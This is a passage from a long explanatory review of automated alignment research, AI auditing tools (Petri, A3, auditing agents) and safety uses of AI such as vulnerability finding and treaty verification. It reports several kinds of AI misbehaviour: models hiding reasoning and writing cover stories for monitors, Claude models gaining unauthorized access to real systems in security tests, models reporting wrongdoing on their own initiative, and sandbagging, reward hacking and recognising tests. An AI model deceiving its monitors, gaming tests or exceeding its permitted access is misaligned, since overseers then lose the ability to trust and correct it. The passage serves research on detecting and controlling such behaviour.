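Reviewers can examine the research itself or the process that produced it, and usually do both. Carlsmith compares this to a detective checking an alibi. A detailed, consistent story is convincing partly because most suspects couldn't invent one, but a superintelligent suspect could. People can also trust a colleague's good faith more easily than an AI's, so they have to examine the AI's work more closely. Debate and other forms of scalable oversight may help, but Carlsmith doubts they would let a large team of average online gig workers judge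 new research in string theory.

Some alignment research is easier to judge because researchers have a number to improve, such as how often a model lies. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which no single number measures success but experiments can show that an idea is wrong. People have a good record of judging this kind of work in physics and biology. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside a model and repeat experiments on it quickly.

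Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy is largely like this, and so are parts of alignment research, such as identifying new threats or making the case that a model is safe. Relativity was original, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

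Companies face many of the same difficulties when they automate capabilities research or biology, so they have a commercial reason to solve them. This should help alignment too, but perhaps not enough. A company can repeat a training run that reward hacking ruined, but it may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case. Companies also might not automate biology until late in an intelligence explosion, when the AI is more powerful and more likely to be scheming.

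### Experiments first

Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For instance, automated researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields arrive at the same results using that model and debate. The automated researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which forms of AI assistance help people find them. To study how a model behaves on work that nobody can check, they could train it on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check.

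These experiments all use questions with known answers to learn about questions whose answers are unknown. The more a safety case differs from a physics problem or a philosophy paper, the less the results will show about whether people can judge it. The experiments also assume that the model isn't scheming. Still, people would learn which methods fail even on the easier questions, and automated researchers could test far more methods than human researchers could.

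A commenter objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. Someone has to realize that one experiment probably measured how quickly the chemicals leave the gap between the cells instead.

Carlsmith replied that thinking of this explanation takes insight, but that people can test it once an AI suggests it. The commenter objected that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something important, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that companies face the same problem when they ask AI for new model designs, so it isn't special to alignment. That is a fair answer about difficulty, but overlooking a way for a model to escape could be catastrophic,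 while overlooking a better design wastes money.

### If the AI is scheming

A scheming AI might sabotage its research, or it might do worse work than it could, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging. Reviewers who can catch honest mistakes may miss sabotage, and even if they catch all of it, they can't use good ideas that the AI withholds.

The simplest solution would be for the first AIs capable of alignment research not to scheme. In 2025 Carlsmith thought this plausible, particularly if such AIs arrived soon, because they would probably resemble the models of the time, which he considered quite unlikely to be scheming. If they did scheme by default, people might detect and prevent it with interpretability and behavioral tests. As a last resort, people might get useful research from a scheming AI by checking all its output and blocking its chances to do harm. Carlsmith finds this option scary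 and would use it only until people had done enough research to rule out scheming in later models. This option suits experiments much better than conceptual work because people could check experimental results without trusting the AI.

### Whether companies will make the effort

Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to shortages of time, data and effort. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train AI on. Companies also have to do a lot of tedious engineering to make AI good at a particular kind of research. Even with a capable and trustworthy AI researcher, companies could run out of time or give it too little computing power.

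Wei Dai suggested in a LessWrong comment that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, and later perhaps by the world's output of chips and electricity, but they can evaluate alignment only through human judgment, which may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure, while an alignment failure may be permanent. If this difference is inherent, no amount of effort will remove it. The people least worried about it will push ahead fastest, so Dai saw laws or social pressure to slow capabilities research as the only apparent solution.

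Carlsmith basically agreed, and already considered restraint extremely important even if automation succeeds. But Dai's argument makes it harder to rely on the safety loop outpacing the capabilities loop. Without restraint, even a company that worked hard on automated alignment research could fall further behind with each generation of AI.

Michael Dickens doubts that companies will work hard on alignment. They assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and Dickens expects them to use human-level AI the same way. Dickens also expects the leading company to have a competitor a few months behind, and to keep saying that it can't switch to alignment yet. Dickens would find a promise to switch at the critical moment more believable from a company that was already putting safety first.

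One commenter replied to Dickens that a small share of AI labor might be enough for alignment. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them in alignment, and adds AI labor equal to 100,000 more in the same proportions. Alignment gains the equivalent of 5,000 researchers and capabilities 95,000. Alignment could keep up if a shortage of computing power held back capabilities research more than alignment research. Carlsmith also notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power, though this could change if researchers had to repeat the early stages of training to prevent scheming. The commenter agreed that a larger share would improve the odds, and that even a few years' pause at roughly human-level AI would help enormously, but considered such a pause unlikely.

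### The September calls for a slowdown

In early September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned. The researcher thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly, Huamani reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within days, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX all said AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

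Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a reason similar to Carlsmith's. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But he also fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would not overpower humanity, but it suggests that the period when AI is useful but not yet too dangerous may end soon.

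The call for a slowdown is some evidence against Dickens, who expected the leading company to insist on going faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic unilaterally promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of progress depended on other companies and governments. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

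Dickens's doubt was about how companies would divide their AI labor. Outside evaluators could help determine what share of that labor goes to alignment, but a company can slow down without changing that share.

### The models that companies haven't released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

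These models are probably capable enough for the lower end of Carlsmith's window, at least for research that people can check. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of research to verify, so this is weaker evidence about whether the same model could write a sound safety case.

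It is harder to tell how close the models are to the upper end of Carlsmith's window. The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives few details of the tests. A model can also be unsafe to release because criminals might misuse it, even if it could never overpower its developer. But the window requires working defenses, and models that people can't contain in tests are a bad sign.

Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These reports weaken Carlsmith's hope that the first capable AI researchers would resemble the models of 2025, though they don't prove that the models are scheming. Companies may have to rely more on checking the research itself, which works worst for conceptual questions.

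Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Those models could help build their successors as well as do alignment research, and they would work inside the companies whose defenses they had overcome in tests. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

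## Using AI labor for safety work other than alignment research

AI labor could prolong the period when AI is useful but not yet too dangerous, by improving people's defenses or helping rival developers agree to slow down. For example, it could find software flaws that a rogue AI would exploit, detect an outbreak of a new virus early, or check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. Carlsmith would count some of this work as risk evaluation or capability restraint rather than safety progress. All of it could give alignment researchers more time, though it wouldn't improve an AI's goals.

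### The tools Forethought would speed up

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people worried about human extinction should speed up the AI tools that make it less likely. They describe three groups of tools:

- Epistemic tools help people see problems coming and think clearly about them. Examples are forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with moral questions.
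- Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could search a huge range of possible deals for one that every side prefers to no deal, and an AI inspector could check that everyone complies.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with a particular danger. Automated alignment research belongs here, along with security that stops people from stealing powerful models, and biosecurity systems that catch attempts to make a pandemic virus or detect its spread.

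Companies will build many of these tools anyway. Forethought thinks extra effort might bring a profitable tool forward by only weeks or months, and a neglected one by many months or even years. A few months can still matter if they change which technology arrives first. Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus is due in March, and a screening system that would catch the order for its DNA is due in June. Speeding up the screening system by four months would have it ready in February, before the threat.

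A group can help get a tool built and adopted sooner in several ways. For an AI negotiation tool, it could collect records of good negotiations and build a benchmark, since developers make faster progress when they have a score to improve. It could write scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, or persuade companies or governments to devote computing power to negotiation. It could also work on obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a confusing interface or diplomats who don't trust the product.

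One advantage of this approach is that people can usually build a useful technology without the consent they would often need from others to delay a dangerous one. Forethought suggested that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this approach. But a tool reduces risk only if the people who need it can act on what it produces, and acting on the output has been the main difficulty in cyberdefense.

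### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly, so they could find exploitable flaws (vulnerabilities) in important software before attackers had similar AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on May 22 that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

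Anthropic itself also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, for security flaws. It lists many of its findings in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed as of November 2. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193.

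The ten thousand are serious flaws in the partners' own software, while the 217 fixed flaws are of any severity and in open-source software, so the two figures don't give a fix rate. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Anthropic later put the project's total for April to July at no fewer than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, based on a survey of some partners (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026), but that figure doesn't show how many the partners fixed either.

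Even for open-source software, 217 is probably too low. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws that maintainers had patched by the same date, including many that the ledger didn't mark as fixed. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes the dashboard's figures from May, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
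| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from about 6 to 12 percent, while the number without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460.

After the AI finds a possible flaw, a security firm usually has to reproduce it and judge how serious it is. Someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainer then designs, tests and releases a patch, and users install it. AI made the first step much easier, but people still did most of the rest. If AI finds 1,000 real flaws a month and maintainers can fix 100, an AI that finds flaws twice as fast only adds another 1,000 unfixed flaws a month. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

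Organizations that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, while volunteers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws. The business customers could assign staff to the work and didn't have to coordinate with strangers, so the pace of patching depends on more than how quickly people can write patches.

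To avoid the wait for human review, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* lets open-source projects opt in to AI reports that no person has checked, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had published 34 such reports by early November. Of these, 19 turned out not to be vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine awaited assessment. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2 percent, but that covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic is now using AI labor for the later steps too. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, including automated patching.

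The backlog is dangerous because someone else may find the same flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the company's usual wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change, which applies in 2027, to the growing chance that AI will rediscover a flaw. A shorter deadline gives maintainers more reason to hurry but no extra time to write patches.

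The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase shows wasted effort. It doesn't show that outsiders found the bugs first, although VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, thinks it means rediscovery is already happening. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. VulnCheck may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders fixed flaws before attackers learned of them.

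Automated alignment research could develop a similar backlog. An AI auditor might report thousands of conversations in which a model seems to deceive its user. Researchers would still have to work out which reports are right, find the cause in training, and fix it without teaching the model to hide the behavior. Alignment researchers usually work at the company that owns the model, which helps, but they don't yet have a standard way to make such fixes.

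### Checking an agreement without revealing secrets

As in Carlsmith's example, two countries may race to develop AI even if both would prefer to go slower, because neither can see what the other is doing. Human inspectors could check, but they would also learn about model designs, customers and security weaknesses, and they couldn't be made to forget what they learned. Forethought proposes using AI systems as arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see.

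Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computing power any training run may use. They could choose and test an AI model together to act as inspector, then install it on a sealed computer that neither can alter alone. The inspected country would give it records of chips, electricity use and training runs. The model would check these for inconsistencies, such as a thousand chips that drew full power for a month with no job listed. It would report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and both countries would watch as its memory was wiped.

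One yes-or-no answer a month carries at most twelve bits of information a year, far too little to leak a model's design, even if the inspector were corrupt. The countries would also have to agree on the question in advance, because a country that could choose the question could learn a secret from a single answer. A "not compliant" verdict would need a further procedure, since the accused country would probably dispute it and the other would want evidence.

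Cryptography can make the records harder to rewrite. When Anthropic adds a flaw to its ledger, it first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can realistically work out the description from the code, but changing even one letter of the description would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that it didn't alter them. An AI developer could also publish hashes of its training records every day, and the inspector could later confirm that the records it received were the originals.

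A hash can't show that a record was true when the developer wrote it, or that there is no secret second data center. Inspectors would need other evidence for that, such as satellite images and records of chip sales, and AI could help compare it.

Verification could give alignment research more time by making promises to slow AI development more believable. Anthropic, for example, has said it is willing to slow down if it can verify that its competitors are slowing down too. Verification helps when both sides want an agreement but distrust prevents it.

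### The dual-use objection

An AI that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview, and expected many companies to develop similar models soon. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats.

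Anthropic's main reply is to give defenders a head start. Finding a flaw first gives them a lasting advantage only once everyone has installed the patch, because an attacker with the same AI can then no longer use that flaw. If AI speeds up only the search for flaws, much of the head start can be lost, as with the thousands of open-source flaws that remain unpatched.

Another reply is to control who can use the dangerous skills. The Hacker News describes a program in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. In a test of 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for users outside the program, 46 for users with defensive access, and none for users permitted to simulate attacks. At that last level, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. The controls therefore depend heavily on checking who the users are, and they don't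 apply to other companies' models.

The objection also applies to AI progress in general. Better scaffolding for research agents would help capability researchers about as much as safety researchers, and a company that automates one kind of research learns how to automate the other. Forethought replies by favoring particular applications over AI as a whole. This is convincing for a tool that screens DNA orders, since the data it needs would do little for a general-purpose model, but much less so for automated research, including automated alignment research.

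### How much trust each task needs

Alignment research requires unusual trust in the AI doing it, because the AI helps judge systems much like itself and unnoticed sabotage could carry over to later models. Tasks without these features require less trust.

Finding software flaws requires the least trust in the AI. The AI can supply an attack that shows the flaw is real, and a person can run it. The AI might hide a flaw, but a different model can search the same code, and the software is no less secure than before. More trust is needed if the AI is searching the computers that confine it, because a scheming model would have a strong reason to hide flaws it could use to escape. Writing patches also requires more trust, because a patch could introduce a new flaw, by accident or on purpose. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a tool in which a person must approve every patch before it ships.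 The AI also needs to be securely confined while it works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during security tests.

People can test a biosecurity screen with disguised versions of known dangerous sequences, and can keep their older screens running beside it. In an AI-assisted negotiation, each side can read the proposed deal and refuse it. The parties have to trust the AI with their secrets, but they only have to trust its judgment if they let it sign for them.

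How much people need to trust an AI forecaster depends on the question. They can score it on thousands of questions that resolve within weeks, but those scores are weaker evidence of how well it forecasts rare events or events decades away. A scheming AI could also forecast honestly about elections and oil prices, then mislead people about whether its successor is dangerous. Relying on an AI's forecasts about AI therefore requires nearly as much trust as relying on its alignment research. Relying on its philosophical advice may require as much, because people can't check the advice against later events.

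An AI treaty inspector has to satisfy two rival countries at once, and if it wrongly reports compliance, the error could go unnoticed for years. The countries could test it by planting violations, much as researchers test their methods on deliberately misaligned models. Forethought also suggests that sufficiently robust AI might enforce some treaty provisions. Because that AI would have power over governments, they would have to trust it at least as much as they would trust an automated alignment researcher.

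## Preparing tools and test environments for automated researchers

People can trust an AI with a task more easily when they can test the result well, but someone has to build the test. An automated alignment researcher needs many such tools before it can start work, and people can build many of them in advance.

### What the agent needs to start

Suppose an agent's job is to make a model less sycophantic, so that it stops agreeing with users who are wrong. The agent needs a target model that it is allowed to retrain, preferably a small one, because the agent may retrain it dozens of times. It also needs two tests to score the target. One counts how often the target gives in to a mistaken user, and the other checks whether the target accepts a correction when the user is right. Without the second test, a model that never admitted a mistake would get a perfect score.

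The agent needs computing power, with a fixed budget per attempt so that it can compare attempts fairly. It also needs a searchable collection of papers and code, without which it may use its computing power on ideas that other people have already tried.

Some test data has to stay where the agent can't read it. Suppose the agent tries 100 training recipes that make no real difference, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 2 points. The best of the 100 will look like an improvement of about 5 points. Testing it on fresh data would show that the improvement was due to chance. A complete record of the attempts would also help, because a reader could see that the agent had picked the best of 100. In its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave its agents a shared forum and a leaderboard, and had monitors watch for cheating.

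### Agents that audit models

Anthropic built some of the first such tools to find problems in models rather than fix them. Audits for hidden goals and other bad tendencies take researchers a lot of time, and nobody can be sure that an audit has found everything. One way to test auditors is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether they find it, which the Superalignment team and Bowman also recommended. A human auditor can take that test only once per model, because afterward they know the answer. An AI auditor can repeat it many times from the same state, so researchers can also measure whether a particular tool helps it succeed more often.

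Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. The first investigates a model by talking to it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on a model that had a hidden goal and that human teams had already investigated. A single run of the agent found the goal 13 percent of the time, and runs often failed because the agent fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. At the single-run rate, four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43 percent of the time. If Anthropic pooled more than four, part of the difficulty was probably recognizing the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this test while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an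 unfamiliar model.

The second agent writes tests for a behavior that a researcher names. In 88 percent of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviors.

The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for any worrying behavior, without a specific target. It found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had implanted, but a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviors: deliberately doing poor research, and writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. People would especially want to rule out both in an automated researcher.

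In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors, so that researchers could compare auditing agents and tools on the same models. Using a larger collection of flawed models makes it less likely that an auditing agent succeeds because of a quirk in one model, though planted flaws may not resemble real ones.

### How Petri runs an audit

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that lets a researcher test a hypothesis about a model's behavior with a few minutes of hands-on work. The researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a seed instruction. An auditor model then plans the test and simulates everything the target model interacts with. It can write the target's system prompt, send it messages as a user, and invent tools and their outputs. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor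 can return to an earlier point and try something else. Afterward, a judge model scores each transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones.

One set of audits tested when models report wrongdoing without permission. The auditor placed the target in a fictional company, gave it a routine job such as summarizing documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Anthropic changed one feature at a time. Models were more likely to report the company if their instructions gave them a lot of independence or if the company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. Some tried to report even harmless "wrongdoing," such as putting sugar in candy. Someone who saw only the total number of reports could easily have mistaken this behavior for a strong concern about harm.

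Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behavior, slightly below GPT-5's. But Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was in a test, which made the comparison hard to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with real users.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make audits harder for the target model to recognize. A separate model checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it, and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. People also rewrote the seed instructions, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for bad behavior appear later and more subtly. On Claude models, the changes together reduced how often the target's output mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3 percent. A reduction of that size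 would lower a rate of 30 percent of audits to about 16 percent. Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes affected cases where the target recognized the test without mentioning it.

Making the audits more realistic also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them did not detect the opportunity. A lower score can therefore mean that the target model missed the opportunity, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

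Petri 2.0 also added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each with two auditors and had three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, score every transcript. That gave 1,086 scores per target and made the results depend less on the blind spots of one company's models.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by showing a judge model an audit transcript beside a transcript of real use and asking which is the test. This method doesn't rely on what the target says. If the judge couldn't tell the two transcripts apart, it would mistake the audit for real use half the time. In ordinary Petri audits for reward hacking, it did so only 4.6 percent of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases to copy from raised this to 32.8 percent.

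Real materials helped much less when the situation itself looked like a test. In an audit where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15 percent, and adding real materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3 percent. This is especially a problem for alignment research, because the situations researchers most want to test are rare and dramatic. In the reward hacking audits, greater realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, though a model better at hiding its behavior might react differently.

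Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to give outsiders more reason to trust the results. The third version lets users change the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the same instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

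### A3: from finding a failure to fixing it

Petri can find a failure but can't repair it. People used to make repairs by hand by defining the right behavior, writing training examples, retraining the model, and repeating until the problem was gone. *A3*, short for Automated Alignment Agent (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), automates this process, starting from a single example of bad behavior.

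One agent guesses what kind of question triggers the failure. A tool called Bloom writes 20 harmful questions of that kind, and the agent pairs them with 20 harmless ones that look similar. The agent sees how often the target fails on each set, then changes its guess slightly to look for related failures. Ten rounds of five or six guesses produce 1,000 to 1,200 harmful questions and as many harmless ones.

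A3 keeps some kinds of question out of training, often the most complicated or unusual, to test whether the repair carries over to them. A second agent retrains the target model on a mixture of harmful questions, harmless questions and ordinary training data, with the correct answers. It reads a log of all earlier attempts, then adjusts the mixture and the training settings. The goal is a failure rate below 5 percent, a loss of no more than 1 percent on tests of general ability, and as few false alarms on harmless questions as possible.

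Zhang and colleagues used A3 on a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to reduce three kinds of failure: sycophancy, taking sides on political questions, and giving in to "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several tricks for getting harmful answers. The retrained model failed much less often on all three. On types of sycophancy question left out of training, it failed 5.3 percent of the time and wrongly resisted a valid correction 1.1 percent of the time. When the agent could only put 20 examples in the model's prompt instead of retraining it, the failure rate was 35 percent.

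For nesting jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a simpler method. They generated ten times as many questions as they needed, kept the 10 percent that produced the worst answers, and trained the model on corrected answers. The model still failed on 12.7 percent of the unfamiliar questions, well above the target. For sycophancy, they also tried an existing set of training data, which made the model worse.

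The results on outside benchmarks were more modest. The model's sycophancy score fell from 68 to 42 percent, and its political neutrality score rose from 45.7 to 70.4 percent, with almost no loss of general ability. The 42 percent isn't directly comparable with the 5.3 percent on A3's own sycophancy test, because the tests are different. But the same system generated both the training questions and the unfamiliar ones, and the outside test suggests that a lot of sycophancy remained.

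A3 was also less effective on another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which quickly lost general abilities when retrained. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues had chosen by hand for Qwen, Llama's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 46 to 12 percent. A3 avoided this by using ordinary data for 85 percent of the training, but that left little of the training for the repair. An agent that chooses new settings for each model is clearly useful here, but this agent still used a training method that people had given it.

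### What to build before better models arrive

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research asked what a company should do if it expected to have AI as good as its top researchers by 2027 and wouldn't accept a delay of more than three months. He wanted the company to keep that AI private and use it largely for safety research. Until then, he wanted it to keep models' written reasoning readable and set up a full team to build monitors. He thought the main obstacle to improving alignment training was a shortage of tests stable enough for researchers to use repeatedly.

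In a post that April, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn distinguished between automating a procedure that people have already designed, as A3 does, and automating the research itself, including the ideas. He thought AI in 2025 was ready for many such procedures but probably not for research, and that people could prepare for both. His proposals, and others from the following year, include several things that a small team could start making now:

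- Procedures that a new model can plug into. Researchers would write the tests in advance, including one for whether the model deliberately underperforms and another for whether it would collude with a model it is supposed to monitor. A model that passed could start looking for weaknesses in other models the same day.
- Metrics that can sort thousands of AI proposals and are hard to game. One commenter suggested giving each metric version numbers and a public list of changes, and paying people who find ways to raise the score without improving what it measures.
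- Research projects written up in enough detail to give to an agent. In some fields, Hobbhahn thinks researchers should spend a meaningful share of their time writing these instead of doing the research.
- Code and documentation that agents can use easily. *Automating AI Safety*, from July 2025, discusses packing codebases into compact files and proposes testing how much one can leave out before an agent's work suffers.
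- Records of finished projects, including meeting notes, drafts and code. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving these to an agent partway through a project and comparing how well it continues with how well people did.

The last proposal is one of the few that would test an agent's research judgment. If the project finished after the agent's training data ends, the agent can't just remember the result. But published papers usually leave out most failed attempts and the reasons for changing direction, so research teams would have to start saving their notes now. The comparison would also need care, since an agent might choose a different direction that was just as good.

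Hobbhahn suggested that a funder could start an organization around one such idea with $2.5 million: $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments, and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before. If the method reliably improved with more spending, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise, the organization would close or try something else.

This kind of work has received some funding. Petri and A3 came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers. *Technical Acceleration Methods for AI Safety* describes an October 2025 symposium where 52 researchers and founders discussed how to speed up the field. David Demitri Africa (2026) reported in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that one group was spending millions more on computing power for safety research, and that the organizations LASR and FAR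 had early plans to automate their projects.

Better models may make much of this equipment unnecessary. Hobbhahn expects AI as capable as top safety researchers to replace almost all of it, but he thinks even a few months' head start is worthwhile, because each model could then immediately help make the next one safer. In response to the suggestion to just wait for better models, one of the people behind *Automating AI Safety* said that researchers can already adapt their code and plans, and that projects that now seem impossible may soon become easy.

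Africa is more worried about defining research questions than about building tools. He expects AI to run nearly all well-specified experiments soon, but to help much less with turning a vague concern into something an experiment can test. For example, researchers who want a test for deceptive alignment first have to define it precisely enough to know that the test measures the right thing. Africa would therefore fund tools and people with good research judgment, and stop paying for people whose main job is to carry out experiments. If he is right, detailed project descriptions are among the most valuable items on the list and among the hardest to produce.

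### Whether the tools also speed up capabilities

The dual-use objection also applies to research tools. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post kept a proposal for a similar startup private because of this concern. Another warned that automating experiments without better theory could set off recursive self-improvement before anyone knew how to keep it safe, and considered automated interpretability especially risky. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, predicts that automation will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research.

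Hobbhahn, like Leike, expects companies to automate capabilities research anyway. He guesses that AI companies already have procedures ready for each new model, such as one for making a smaller, cheaper version, and he wants safety researchers to have procedures ready too. He also wants companies to use new models for safety work first and to give early access to people working on defenses.

This reply is stronger for specialized tools, as it was with Forethought's. A collection of models with hidden goals is of little use to someone trying to build a smarter model, but a safety group that publishes better software for running experiments may help capabilities researchers at companies that haven't built their own. The group could share the tests widely and limit who gets the general-purpose software, though some safety researchers would then lack access to that software too.

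Early access for safety teams depends on the companies that own the models. One commenter therefore wanted an independent organization, with no team training frontier models "down the hall", to automate alignment research. Another replied that this work needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, so people who want to do it might be better off joining a company's safety team first.

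## The April 2026 experiment: Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which a team of Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, an open alignment problem where results can be measured with a single score. Both the problem and the score came from OpenAI's 2023 study. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the possible improvement over the weak teacher that the strong student achieves.

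### The setup

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had about eight times as many. Wen and colleagues picked this pair because the teacher did better than chance but far worse than the student could, and because the student trained in under two hours, which let the agents try many ideas.

The experiment used three tasks. In the chat task, the model predicted which of two replies a person would prefer, and in the math and coding tasks, it judged whether a solution was correct. The agents developed their methods on chat because on the other two tasks they kept finding ways to get the answers without using the teacher. The methods were later tested on math and coding to see whether they worked beyond chat. Each task's test questions included some from a different or harder source than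 the training questions.

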